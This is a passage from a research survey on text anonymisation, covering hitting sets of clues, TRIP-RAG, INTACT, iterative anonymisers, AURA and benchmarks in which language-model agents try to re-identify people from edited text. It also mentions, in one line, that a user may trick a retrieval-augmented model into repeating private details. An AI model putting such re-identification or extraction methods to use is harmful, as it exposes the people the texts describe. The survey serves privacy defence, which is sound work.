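The objections lower estimates of entity reconstruction the most. The corrected estimate is zero where the attacker had trained on the original documents, and the test on unseen documents produced almost no names of private people. High recovery rates from experiments where the attacker trained on the originals are poor evidence of how much a reader who has never seen the original could recover.

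Correcting for guessing lowers estimates of attribute inference by less, but nobody has properly measured by how much. With the hypothetical guessing rate used above, the leakage rate after masking would be 56% instead of the reported 66%. A higher guessing rate would lower it further, and the correction could be large for an attribute such as sex, where guessing is right about half the time.

Press coverage hardly inflates the estimates for people whose lives others have written about, because an attacker can read the same pages. But a success rate from a hand-picked set of such people can't be applied to everyone else. Memory is a more serious concern for the interviews that Wen and Li built around real people, though it can explain only part of the agents' success, because two of the best agents did much worse without web search.

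## When is it enough to remove only some entities?

Hiding a single detail was enough to protect the nurse in the earlier example, but only if it was the right one. A smaller invented case shows what makes a selection work. Mari, Tom and Ines are the only librarians at a branch library. One of them has written an anonymous complaint, which mentions that its author works evenings, cycles to work, plays the cello and speaks Welsh. The manager who reads it knows these facts about the three of them:

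| | A: works evenings | B: cycles | C: plays the cello | D: speaks Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mari | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tom | yes | no | no | no |
| Ines | no | yes | yes | no |

The manager can work out that the author is Mari from Welsh alone, from evenings and cycling together, or from evenings and the cello together. Cycling and the cello together are not enough, because they also fit Ines.

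A *sufficient set* is a group of clues that together allow an inference, but no longer do if any one of them is removed. This letter's sufficient sets are {A,B}, {A,C} and {D}. A *hitting set* contains at least one clue from every sufficient set. A and D form a hitting set, so hiding them leaves the manager unable to choose between Mari and Ines. Hiding B and D fails because evenings and the cello remain, and only Mari fits both.

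After A and D are removed, the manager still has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on the publisher's standard. Under a stricter standard that requires all three librarians to remain possible, the publisher has to hide all four clues, because each one alone rules out at least one librarian.

### Why a hitting set blocks the inference

A reader can no longer make an inference exactly when the editor has removed at least one clue from every set of clues sufficient for it. If the editor leaves even one sufficient set intact, the reader can still make the inference.

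If every sufficient set has lost a clue, the reader can't make the inference from what remains. If they could, we could remove the remaining clues one at a time until we couldn't remove another without breaking the inference. The clues left would then be a sufficient set that had lost nothing, which contradicts the assumption that every sufficient set has lost a clue.

The first half of this argument assumes that extra clues never undo an inference, a property that logicians call *monotonicity*. Ordinary text doesn't always have this property. If a message mentions both Hexham and Kendal, a reader may be unable to tell which is the writer's home. If an editor masks only "Kendal", the reader can then infer that it is Hexham.

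Building on work from the 1980s, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the same relationship for explanations of machine-learning models in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. Suppose a model refuses someone a loan. One kind of explanation lists details of the application that guarantee a refusal whatever the other details are. Another lists details that could reverse the decision if changed. If neither kind includes unnecessary details, every explanation of the second kind is a hitting set for those of the first kind, and vice versa.

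The librarians' letter shows the relationship in both directions. Its minimal hitting sets are {A,D} and {B,C,D}, and the minimal hitting sets of those two are the original sets, {A,B}, {A,C} and {D}. A program that can list every way to block an inference can therefore also list every way to make it.

### Why scoring clues one at a time can fail

One way to choose what to hide is to score each clue by its *marginal risk*, which is how much the document's estimated privacy risk falls when only that clue is hidden. In this letter, every clue scores zero because hiding any one of them alone leaves the estimated risk unchanged.

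| Clue hidden | What still identifies Mari |
|---|---|
| A: evenings | Welsh |
| B: cycling | Welsh, or evenings with the cello |
| C: cello | Welsh, or evenings with cycling |
| D: Welsh | Evenings with cycling, or evenings with the cello |

The manager can identify Mari with certainty before and after each change, so a tool that hides only clues with a positive score would leave the letter as it is.

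This result follows from the definitions, not from experiments, and it applies to any document in which extra clues never undo an inference. Hiding one clue blocks the inference only if every set of clues that is sufficient for the inference includes it. If no clue is in every such set, every marginal risk is zero, however easily a reader can work out the secret. In the earlier iPhone example, either of two statements gave away the writer's age, so the marginal risk of each was zero.

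Scoring clues one at a time can also lead a tool to hide too much. If {A,B,C} were the only sufficient set, hiding any one of the three clues would block the inference, so all three would get the highest score. A tool that hides every high-scoring clue would then remove all three, although removing one would be enough.

Recalculating the scores after each removal doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the tool hides "Welsh" first, "evenings" then gets a positive score. But every score in the first round is zero, so the tool may start with "cycling" instead, and then every score in the second round is zero too.

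Working in the opposite direction is safer. The editor hides everything, then restores the clues one at a time, hiding a clue again if it would let the manager identify Mari. The editor can restore cycling and the cello, but adding either evenings or Welsh would identify her, so those two stay hidden. This takes only one check per clue and doesn't require a list of sufficient sets.

The result depends on the order in which clues are restored, though. An editor who restores evenings first has to keep the other three clues hidden, one more than necessary. The method also needs a reliable test of what the reader can infer, because with a weak attacking model, some clues would look safe when they aren't.

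### Why the smallest selection is hard to find

It is easy to find a hitting set for a list of sufficient sets, because hiding every clue works. Finding the smallest hitting set is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every list as the lists grow.

Choosing which clues to hide is difficult because the value of hiding one depends on which others the editor hides. Suppose there are six sufficient sets. Clue X belongs to sets 1, 2 and 3, clue Y to sets 4, 5 and 6, and clue Z to sets 1, 2, 4 and 5. A *greedy* method, which always picks the clue that belongs to the most remaining sets, starts with Z. It then has to add X for set 3 and Y for set 6, so it hides three clues when X and Y would have been enough. Checking every selection avoids this mistake, but the number of selections doubles with each extra clue and soon becomes too large to check.

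Even so, NP-hardness describes the worst case, and *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can find smallest hitting sets in practice. Zhu and colleagues use a greedy approximation for their version of the problem.

For a single document, compiling the list of sufficient sets is probably harder. *Topology of Privacy* (2017) proves that one form of this task, finding the smallest set of a person's attributes that implies another attribute, is NP-hard too. Testing a set of clues also requires deciding what the reader knows.

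Some programs make the task manageable by assuming that the reader knows only what is in a database. Chakaravarthy, Gupta and colleagues describe one they built, called ERASE, in *Efficient Techniques for Document Sanitization*. In one example, they gave it a database of 2,645 diseases with their symptoms, tests, treatments and risk factors, and marked 550 of the diseases as secret. They ran it on a paragraph from a doctor's message to a patient. Sweating is a symptom of hundreds of diseases, but in this database the combination of sweating, weight loss and fatigue pointed to HIV, so ERASE removed "sweating". One version of ERASE removes the fewest terms possible, while a faster version for long documents may remove more than necessary.

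Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision*, did something similar for people, using facts from Wikidata. Their program first masks any term that fits fewer than five people. It then checks pairs of the remaining terms, then triples and so on, and masks one term from any combination that fits fewer than five. In their example, "Lisbon" and "Freamunde" together fit only one person. They used the program's decisions to train a language model, which can process texts about people who are not in Wikidata.

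### When partial removal is safe

Hiding a hitting set protects a real document only under five conditions.

The list of sufficient sets must be complete for the reader in question. Suppose the librarian's letter also mentions taking last Friday off. The editor can't identify the librarian from this detail, but the manager approved the leave and knows that only Mari was away. We therefore have to make assumptions about what the reader knows. For example, the annotators of *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) assumed that attackers have only publicly available knowledge when choosing what to mask, so their choices may not protect someone from a colleague.

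Gaps in a database can cause the same failure. Papadopoulou and colleagues' program masks a term only when a combination matches one to four people. If Wikidata lacks one of the facts the text gives about a person, the combination may match nobody, and the program leaves it unmasked.

Removing only some entities is enough only if readers can't recover the hidden clues from outside sources or from the rest of the data. For example, a court might mask the name of a claimant's employer but leave the case number, which a public list of hearings links to the employer's name. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which people's states of residence were blanked out in a synthetic tax table, and ordinary data-cleaning software reconstructed them all. The paper's method hides further cells to block such inferences,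 then checks whether a reader could infer those cells too, and repeats until it finds no more leaks.

The replacement must be broad enough to fit more than one person. If the editor changes "I speak Welsh" to "I speak a Celtic language", the sentence still fits only Mari. Even a broad description may rule out some possibilities. In an example from Pappachan and colleagues, a reader can't work out an employee's hourly pay but can tell that it is below $200. Under their strictest standard that counts as a leak, because the reader has learned something new about the hidden value. Few editors of ordinary documents could meet that standard, but a publisher still has to decide how much narrowing to allow.

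The editor must change repeated mentions too. Hiding "I speak Welsh" does not help if the last paragraph refers to "my Welsh choir", because each mention is a sufficient set by itself. Variants are easy to miss, so Papadopoulou and colleagues added alternative forms to their index, including initials for first names, different date formats and pairs such as "Austria" and "Austrian".

Finally, the removal itself must not reveal what was removed. If a clinic masks the diagnosis only for patients with HIV, anyone who knows the policy can infer that a masked diagnosis is HIV. Pappachan and colleagues describe a less obvious case. Two employees, Bobby and Danny, have the same ZIP code, and Bobby's state is secret. Since a ZIP code determines the state, a reader could look up Danny's state and infer Bobby's, so the system hides Danny's ZIP code. But a reader who knows why the system hid it can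 conclude that the two men share a ZIP code, and therefore a state.

Pappachan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the reader can't tell which cells are secret. That assumption rarely holds for masked text, because a label such as [LOCATION] shows that the editor hid something. Realistic substitutes are harder to spot, but a determined reader may still notice them. Al Ameen describes how investors estimated a retailer's sales from its sequential order numbers. When the retailer began skipping numbers, observers detected this by taking counts at timed intervals.

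### Facts with one carrier and facts with two

Al Ameen tested partial removal on 16 invented firms. The experiment used 188 facts, each stated in a single sentence of a news article written for the experiment. This sentence, which a reader needs to learn the fact, is called the fact's *carrier*. Al Ameen's program generalised the carriers. For example, in a sentence saying who had final approval over major decisions, it replaced the board of directors with the firm's "senior governance". Al Ameen also tried deleting the carriers, and leaving them in place while adding neutral true sentences. The table shows how many facts each reader could recover.

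| Treatment | Al Ameen's program | Gemma 4 | Llama 3.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 114 | 134 | 126 | 158 |
| Generalising, plus two deletions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting every carrier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding neutral sentences | 188 | 119 | 147 | 134 | 162 |

Generalising alone hid 186 of the 188 facts from Al Ameen's program, and deleting the carriers of the other two hid those as well. The program had still found those two because it misread the generalised sentences, not because the sentences were too specific. Generalising also changed 40% fewer characters than deleting every carrier.

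These results are good evidence that replacing a sentence with a true but vaguer one can hide a fact as well as deleting it does. They don't show that a tool can choose the right combination of clues, because each fact had only one carrier by design and the program knew which sentence it was. The smallest hitting set was always that one sentence, so editing it was bound to hide the fact, as Al Ameen acknowledges. Even in this easy case, one fact partly leaked, because an unchanged sentence near a carrier let the language models work out roughly what kind of skill a firm was hiring for.

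Al Ameen ran a smaller test in which each fact had two carriers. Sixteen invented people each had two separate records stating how many children they had, and two stating which email provider they used. Deleting one record of each pair left all 32 facts recoverable, as the derivation above predicts. After Al Ameen deleted a hitting set of the records that supported each fact, the program could no longer read any of the 32. Guessing the most common answer was still right for 22 of them, and deleting records cannot prevent this.

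A sufficient set of deletions is harder to find when an inference depends on a pattern instead of a statement. Al Ameen also used a program to estimate when people woke up and went to sleep from the times of their online activity. Deleting about 1% of each person's records, chosen to mislead this program, reduced its correct answers from 21 of 32 to 13. The same deletions reduced the correct answers of a second program, which estimated the hours differently, only from 16 to 15.

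### Removing the posts behind an inference

Al Ameen planted the carriers in the invented records used in these tests. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the evidence in people's existing posts. Their program turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts, uses GPT-4o to infer attributes such as age or income from it, and cites the posts behind each inference. For real Reddit users, it typically cited about 3% of a person's posts.

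To test whether the cited posts mattered, Khan and colleagues chose 30 Reddit users and 30 synthetic users whose attributes the program had inferred correctly. They deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the network and repeated the inference. For comparison, they deleted the same number of posts at random.

| Posts deleted | Inferences still correct, Reddit users | Inferences still correct, synthetic users |
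|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random posts | 88.3% | 80.9% |
| Cited posts | 73.3% | 66.4% |

The cited posts clearly mattered more than random ones. In one case, the program inferred from several remarks about budgeting, part-time work and student life that a synthetic user had a low income. Its answer stayed the same when random posts were removed, but changed to "medium" when the cited ones were removed.

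The 15-point difference between the last two rows is a fairer measure of the effect than the full drop from 100%. Khan and colleagues selected only inferences that were correct the first time, so random variation when the program ran again could only lower the rate. This may explain much of the drop after random deletion.

Khan and colleagues suggest that someone might greatly reduce the risk by changing a small fraction of their posts. Their results support this only weakly, because nearly three-quarters of the inferences about Reddit users survived even though the test deleted whole posts. Hiding only the named entities in those posts would presumably have had less effect. The posts cited for an inference may be enough to support it, but other posts may support it too. For example, a manager asked how she identified Mari might mention evenings and cycling, but deleting both would still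 leave the clue about Welsh. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that long histories may contain substitute clues and that people may need to check and rewrite their posts repeatedly.

### Finding groups of weak clues

*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests whether detectors can find the groups of clues that an editor would need to break up. It contains 5,000 synthetic messages, each with a list of the attributes its sender wants to hide. In one example, a guest asks a hotel for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and the grams of carbohydrate in the food, which together suggest diabetes.

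To build the groups, the researchers had a language model rate how strongly the clues supported the right answer, from 0 (chance) to 1 (certainty). A group of two to four clues had to score at least 0.5, while each clue in it had to score below 0.45 by itself. These limits are close together. For a person's sex, where chance is 50%, a single clue could make the model up to 72% confident, and a group might make it only 75% confident. Most clues scored well below the limit, though, with a median of 0.24.

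A detector receives the message, the sender's true attributes and a list of which attributes to hide. It has to return each group of clues that reveals a hidden attribute, and name the attribute. The score runs from 0 to 100, and incomplete groups and false alarms lower it.

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B, the best model tested that runs on a single consumer graphics card | 24.2 |
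| Best existing privacy detector | 6.2 |
| Presidio | 0.0 |

Presidio's score is unsurprising, because the benchmark assumes that a tool like it has already removed the explicit identifiers. The gap between the large hosted models and the small local ones matters more in practice, because someone who checks a message with a hosted model has to send that model the text they want to protect.

Training can close much of this gap. A model with only four billion parameters scored 7.7 before training and 79.8 after training on 3,500 of the messages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.6 on the same test set. But the test messages came from the same generator as the training messages, so the trained model may do much worse on real ones.

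People also found the task hard. Four of the researchers checked 200 messages and scored 23.0 without help. With suggestions from Claude Opus 5, they scored 53.7, below the model's own 60.1, because they mostly kept its suggestions and seldom found the groups it had missed.

This benchmark rewards finding every clue in a group, but hiding one clue can be enough to block an inference, so a high score wouldn't prove that a detector can choose what to hide. Which clue it hides also matters, because some groups contain more clues than the inference needs. In 63% of the four-clue groups checked for this, three of the clues were enough for the inference, so hiding the fourth would not block it.

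Readers also don't always agree on which groups are sufficient. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of 795 groups, and both accepted that the clues supported the intended answer for 77% of them. When three other language models were asked to infer the attribute, each was right for about 70% of the groups, compared with 20% by chance.

The synthetic messages probably make the task look easier than it is in ordinary writing, where the same fact tends to show in many places. The researchers searched 700 documents written by people and found 20 groups of clues that passed their checks, all in political speeches and court transcripts, and all revealing the speaker's occupation. In one speech, the phrase "I rise today", a thank-you to "Senator Reid" and a mention of the Senate's opening prayer together showed that the speaker was an American legislator. Four large models found only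 about half of the marked clues in these 20 documents, but they often pointed instead to others that were just as genuine, such as a senator's reference to holding town-hall meetings. Hiding only the marked clues would have left these others in the text.

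## Do methods that hide only the riskiest details work?

Nobody can list every combination of clues that might identify someone in a large collection of documents. Several methods therefore estimate how risky each detail is and how necessary it is to the text, then hide only the details that seem both risky and unnecessary.

TRIP-RAG, built by Zhu and colleagues, hides only the riskiest details in documents used for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from a collection of documents, such as a clinic's records. An encoder turns each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system also encodes each user's question, finds the documents with the closest embeddings and gives them to the model. Organisations often keep these collections on a cloud provider's servers, where the provider could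 read them, and a user may be able to trick the model into repeating private details. TRIP-RAG edits the documents before they are uploaded.

### How TRIP-RAG chooses what to hide

A named entity recognition model first lists the entities in a text. TRIP-RAG then gives each entity three scores:

- **Marginal privacy risk, S_priv:** the fall in risk from hiding this entity alone, as a small language model estimates it.
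- **Topical relevance, S_retr:** how close the entity's own embedding is to the document's. A high score suggests that people searching for the document would use this word.
- **Knowledge divergence, S_knw:** how far the document's embedding moves when the entity is hidden.

The system combines them into a priority,

Ψ = αS_priv − βS_retr − γS_knw,

and hides every entity whose priority exceeds a threshold. Zhu and colleagues set α to 1, β to 0.5 and γ to 0.4. Suppose, with invented scores, that a patient's age has a privacy risk of 0.30, a relevance of 0.20 and a divergence of 0.10. Its priority is 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.16, which is above the threshold of 0.0526 for medical texts, so the system hides it. A drug that scores 0.05, 0.60 and 0.50 has a priority of −0.45 and stays.

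In one real example, a man asks whether some supplements would help him and his wife conceive. TRIP-RAG replaces his age and sex with "a certain age" and "a gender" but keeps the supplements and the doctor's advice to take folic acid. Full redaction replaces all of these products with "a medication", which makes the advice useless.

To set the threshold, Zhu and colleagues had a language model read a few sample texts and pick the entities that needed hiding, instructing it to consider what the entities revealed together. They then chose a threshold that fitted those entities' scores. This is the only step that directly accounts for combinations of entities, and it produces one threshold for the whole dataset.

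Like any method that scores entities one at a time, TRIP-RAG can underrate clues that reveal the same thing, because hiding either one alone may not lower the risk. Subtracting the other two scores makes this worse. Unless those scores can be negative, an entity with no marginal risk has a priority of zero or less, and TRIP-RAG will always keep it.

Another problem is that the risk model was trained on ratings of how sensitive a type of detail seems, which is much the same idea as the lists of entity types that TRIP-RAG is meant to improve on. Zhu and colleagues used 200 samples from each dataset, rated by two people. The model's scores closely match people's ratings, with a rank correlation of about 0.91, but the raters followed a guide based on types of detail. In the guide, names and phone numbers score at least 0.7, ages between 0.4 and 0.7, diagnoses between 0.1 and 0.4, and common drug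 names below 0.1. The guide's example of a common drug name is insulin, the word that revealed Nora's diabetes.

### What the tests measured

Zhu and colleagues tested TRIP-RAG on more than 100,000 doctor-patient conversations and on 70,000 questions and answers based on Enron e-mails. They compared it with three alternatives. Full redaction replaces every detected entity with a general description. Paraphrasing uses a language model to extract and reword the important parts. LPRAG swaps entities for randomly chosen substitutes.

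In the table, "retrieval" is the share of the five documents found before anonymisation that the system still found afterwards. "Answer" measures how closely the wording of the model's answers matches reference answers, from 0 to 1. Both are averages over three encoders. "Leakage" is the rate at which an attacker could extract private entities from the model's answers.

| Method | Chats: retrieval | Chats: answer | Chats: leakage | E-mails: retrieval | E-mails: answer | E-mails: leakage |
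|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100% | 0.134 | 0.23 | 100% | 0.694 | 0.63 |
| Full redaction | 52% | 0.076 | not reported | 44% | 0.265 | not reported |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 0.066 | 0.19 | 43% | 0.114 | 0.26 |
| LPRAG | 46% | 0.071 | 0.21 | 55% | 0.322 | 0.48 |
| TRIP-RAG | 74% | 0.089 | 0.17 | 71% | 0.456 | 0.33 |

TRIP-RAG clearly preserves more than full redaction does, especially for retrieval. Medical answers improve only slightly and are still much further from the reference wording than answers based on the original text.

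The privacy results are weaker. Zhu and colleagues describe TRIP-RAG's protection as comparable to full anonymisation, but their leakage results leave out full redaction. They may mean the comparison with LPRAG, which they also call a full-anonymisation method and which leaked more than TRIP-RAG. Full redaction would probably have leaked less than TRIP-RAG, because it hides everything TRIP-RAG hides and more.

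TRIP-RAG removed only about a quarter of the leakage from the medical chats and half from the e-mails. Paraphrasing leaked less than TRIP-RAG on the e-mails, at 0.26 against 0.33. Zhu and colleagues say this is because paraphrasing removed too much text, and its very low answer score supports that explanation. The results cover only entities that the recognition model found, and a manual check showed that it missed some.

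Two figures in the paper's abstract need correcting. It puts the loss in retrieval at less than 35%, but with one encoder, the top-ranked document changed for 39% of the medical questions. It also reports an improvement in answers of up to 56%, but that is the improvement over paraphrasing, which had the worst answers. The improvement over full redaction was at most 28%.

### What the security proof assumes

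Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that a reader can't recover the hidden entities. The proof uses a game in which a challenger picks two entities with the same general description, such as two cities that would both become "a location". The challenger secretly puts one of them into a text, replaces it with the description and shows the result to an attacker, who has to say which one it was. The edited text is the same in both cases, so the attacker can only guess.

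The game works because the challenger puts either city into the same text. This assumes that the surrounding text is independent of the hidden entity, which is exactly what critics of entity removal dispute. Someone who writes about Paris mentions different things from someone who writes about Hexham. By Bayes' rule,

P(entity | text) ∝ P(entity) × P(context | entity).

The first factor is how likely the entity was before the reader saw the text. The second is how likely the surrounding words would be if that entity were the right one. If the second factor is the same for every candidate, the reader learns nothing new from the text, and the proof holds.

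Suppose a masked note says the patient has "a condition" and injects insulin, and the reader initially thinks diabetes and asthma are equally likely. If 30% of notes about diabetes mention injecting insulin but only 0.3% of notes about asthma do, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of diabetes, so the reader can be 99% sure of it. TRIP-RAG may well leave "insulin" in such a note because its rating guide treats common drug names as harmless.

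The proof shows that the replacement phrase reveals nothing beyond the entity's category. The same is true of a label such as [LOCATION], yet a model still inferred New York from a gift shop and some billboards mentioned in a text masked with such labels. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that TRIP-RAG resists inference better than ordinary masking.

### From scoring details to attacking the text

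Researchers had tried to rank details by risk before TRIP-RAG. Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators*, compared five risk indicators on Wikipedia biographies and European Court of Human Rights judgments. They applied each indicator to the details that human annotators had considered and measured how well its choices of what to hide matched the annotators'. The table shows the results for the court judgments.

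| Indicator: hide a detail if … | Share of hidden words that annotators also hid | Share of annotators' hidden words that it hid |
|---|---|---|
| Always (for comparison) | 52% | 100% |
| A language model finds it hard to predict | 61% | 93% |
| A classifier flags its wording | 74% | 92% |
| A classifier flags it in context | 87% | 95% |
| It helps a model predict other details | 52% | 100% |
| Searching for it finds a page about the person | 95% | 13% |

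The classifier that uses the context around a detail did best. It learned from more than 1,000 court judgments annotated by people, and few other kinds of document have such annotations. Because it was trained to reproduce the annotators' decisions, it has no independent way to detect a risk they overlooked.

Only one indicator is designed to capture combinations of details. It measures how much one detail reveals about another. In one biography, hiding "television producer" made it much harder for a language model to predict the word "American" elsewhere in the sentence, so the job helped reveal that word. But at the threshold that best fitted the annotators' choices, the indicator hid nearly every detail, so it did no better than hiding everything.

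The web-search indicator found only 1% of the indirect identifiers in the judgments. To limit the number of searches, the researchers looked up each detail separately. The low figure is consistent with indirect identifiers seldom leading to a person on their own, but the search also checked only the first 20 results.

Another approach is to attack the edited text. Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, built a system called INTACT that starts with a list of details to hide and decides how much information each replacement can safely keep. For each detail, it works like this:

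1. A language model writes five true but broader replacements and ranks them from the most specific to the most general.
2. The same model reads the whole edited document with one of these replacements in place and makes five guesses at the original words.
3. The system chooses the most specific replacement for which every guess fails.
4. If the model can guess the original from all five, the system uses a type label.

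Names and codes always get a label, and fixed rules generalise most dates.

This procedure accounts for combinations of details in a way that TRIP-RAG doesn't, because the model guesses from the whole document. It also errs on the safe side, because when INTACT tests a detail, the details it hasn't reached yet still have their most specific replacements. The finished document therefore usually gives a reader less information than the model had.

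INTACT chose the most specific replacement for 53% of the details and fell back on a label for 22%. A human rater judged 93% of its replacements true, compared with 20% for a version of Presidio that has GPT-3.5 invent substitutes. But 15% of INTACT's replacements, though true, were no broader than the original. For "unemployed", all five suggestions were synonyms or near-synonyms, such as "jobless".

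Pilán and colleagues measured re-identification with a classifier trained on other parts of 2,536 rulings, including the rulings in the test. It matched about 10% of the edited texts to the right person, compared with 0.04% by guessing. Generalising the details instead of deleting them made little difference to this rate, and even always choosing the most specific replacement added only 2.2 percentage points. In this test, most of the remaining risk came from text that the annotators had left alone, and a system that only edits a given list of details can't reduce that risk.

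INTACT's own attacker was Mistral 7B, a small model. A stronger one might guess originals that it missed.

### Rewriting until the attacker fails

The iterative anonymiser of Staab and colleagues uses two language models, or one model in two roles, and doesn't need a list of words to hide. The attacker reads the text, infers attributes such as age and location, and explains its reasoning. The anonymiser then rewrites the passages that led to those inferences. The two steps repeat until the attacker can't infer any of the attributes or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

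The attacker's explanations allow the anonymiser to remove clues that contain no entities. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex. The attacker then relied on subtler features of the language, and after the second round it could no longer infer the writer's sex with certainty. On the Reddit profiles, three rounds reduced the accuracy of attribute inference from 86.7% to 45.3%.

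But the method needs a list of attributes to attack, and its success depends heavily on that list. Krčo and colleagues ran it with four lists on RAT-Bench, their set of synthetic texts about people with rare combinations of details. The table gives the percentage of people re-identified.

| Attributes given to the anonymiser | Easy | Hard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact 15 used in the benchmark | 2 | 18 | 18 |
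| Those 15 plus 10 others | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| Presidio's generic list | 56 | 84 | 26 |
| No anonymisation | 100 | 98 | 32 |

The iterative anonymiser did better on the easy texts than any of the 12 tools in the main comparison when it was given the exact list of attributes. But with Presidio's list, it did worse than Presidio, which left 41% of people re-identified. The attacker only tries to infer attributes on the list, so nothing prompts the anonymiser to remove clues to any others.

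A publisher rarely knows which attributes matter in a given document. Adding 10 irrelevant attributes did little harm, so a long list is safer than a short one. Even the 2% may be optimistic, because GPT-4.1 was the attacker both during anonymisation and in the final test.

The method also needs a capable model, and using a hosted one means sending it the unedited text. In *Look Twice before You Leap*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the same loop on small models that fit on a home computer. Llama 3 8B reduced an expressive story to a vague summary, partly because the attacker kept reporting inferences that the text didn't support. Their system, RLAA, has the model check each inference before acting on it, and stops editing when no valid ones remain.

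Duan and colleagues justify this with the ratio of the usefulness lost in a round of editing to the fall in the attacker's success. Taken literally, the ratio has the same flaw as marginal risk. Removing one of two clues to someone's age makes the document less useful without improving privacy, so the edit would never look worthwhile. RLAA avoids this in practice because it checks whether an inference is valid as a whole instead of calculating the ratio, so the anonymiser can remove both clues in the same round.

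### Keeping what the writer needs to say

Another way to limit the damage is to tailor the edits to the text's purpose. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called IntentAnony. A language model first identifies the writer's purpose, such as expressing a feeling or sharing information. It then collects the clues that together support each inference about the writer. Rules set how much may be revealed about each attribute, given the text's purpose and setting. The model removes clues that don't serve the purpose and keeps or generalises those that do.

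Shen and colleagues tested it on two collections of Reddit-style texts. The attacker's accuracy is the share of personal attributes it inferred correctly. The usefulness score combines measures such as readability and how much of the original meaning and wording remains.

| Method | PersonalReddit: attacker's accuracy | PersonalReddit: usefulness | SynthPAI: attacker's accuracy | SynthPAI: usefulness |
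|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65.0% | 1.000 | 60.7% | 1.000 |
| Azure masking | 41.1% | 0.833 | 49.9% | 0.807 |
| Iterative anonymiser | 36.5% | 0.789 | 33.4% | 0.721 |
| IntentAnony | 35.3% | 0.923 | 41.0% | 0.923 |

IntentAnony preserved much more of the text than the iterative anonymiser on both collections. It protected privacy about as well on PersonalReddit but clearly less well on SynthPAI. Shen and colleagues still rank it first on both because their overall score is the usefulness score minus the share of the attacker's original accuracy that remains, so higher usefulness can offset weaker privacy. A publisher who cares more about privacy could reasonably prefer the iterative anonymiser for texts like those in SynthPAI.

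The averages also hide large differences between attributes. On PersonalReddit, IntentAnony reduced the attacker's correct inferences of location from 59% to 10%, but those of income barely changed, going from 74% to 75%. Some of these correct inferences may be lucky guesses, but the test has no guessing baseline to show how many.

The detail a writer most needs to keep may also be the most identifying. Nora wrote her message to tell someone that a swan had crashed through her roof. A tool guided by that purpose would presumably keep the swan, so her neighbour would still recognise her.

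### Defending against agents that search the web

These tests used attackers that had only the text or a fixed collection of documents. AURA, the defence that Li and colleagues tested on 53 real interviews with professionals, is designed for agents that can search the web. It addresses the problem of choosing the right attributes by making a new list for each document:

1. A model with web search reads the interview and looks for details that could identify this particular person. It adds them to a standard list of eight attributes, such as age, location and occupation.
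2. The iterative anonymiser rewrites the text to remove clues to everything on the list. AURA keeps only a record of which passages changed.
3. A model writes several sets of replacements for those passages and leaves the rest of the original text intact.
4. AURA rejects versions that are still too specific where it can, then picks the one that reveals least, using usefulness only to break ties.

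Li and colleagues chose the 53 interviews because an agent could already identify the interviewee, or a small group that included them. The table shows how many people three attacking agents still identified. The last column gives the share of information that remained, measured by pairing facts about the interviewee with facts about what they said.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
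|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| Single rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Single rewrite, minimal instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Iterative anonymiser | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1, eight attributes only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1, list made for each interview | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, list made for each interview | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

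AURA's protection comes mainly from tailoring the list of attributes to each interview. With only the eight standard attributes, it protected people about as well as the iterative anonymiser while keeping more information. Adding attributes specific to each interview at least halved the number of people each attacker identified, with almost no further loss of information. The choice of attributes also mattered most in the RAT-Bench results.

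The single rewrites show that more instructions don't always help. The detailed prompt specified what to preserve as well as what to change, and agents identified about twice as many people from its rewrites as from those made with the minimal prompt.

The Qwen version is the fairest test because the model that made its lists was not one of the three attackers. Still, the results cover only three agents and 53 interviews. An agent that could identify 5% of people in general would identify none out of 53 in about one test in 15. Li and colleagues also warn that their results don't establish protection against future models.

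### Which methods offer a guarantee?

INTACT, IntentAnony, RLAA, AURA and the iterative anonymiser give no formal guarantee. Their results show that certain models failed to infer certain things, and a better attacker could succeed on the same text. TRIP-RAG has a proof, but it covers only what the replacement phrase reveals.

Some older methods can guarantee a minimum number of possible answers if the reader knows only what is in a given database. ERASE and the Wikidata program, for example, remove terms until the remaining text matches enough diseases or people. A related standard, *t-plausibility*, requires that at least t different documents could have produced the edited text.

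*Local differential privacy* doesn't depend on what the reader knows. It requires the software to choose replacements at random, so that no output is much more likely with one original than with another. If x and x′ are two possible originals and y is the output, then

P(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x′).

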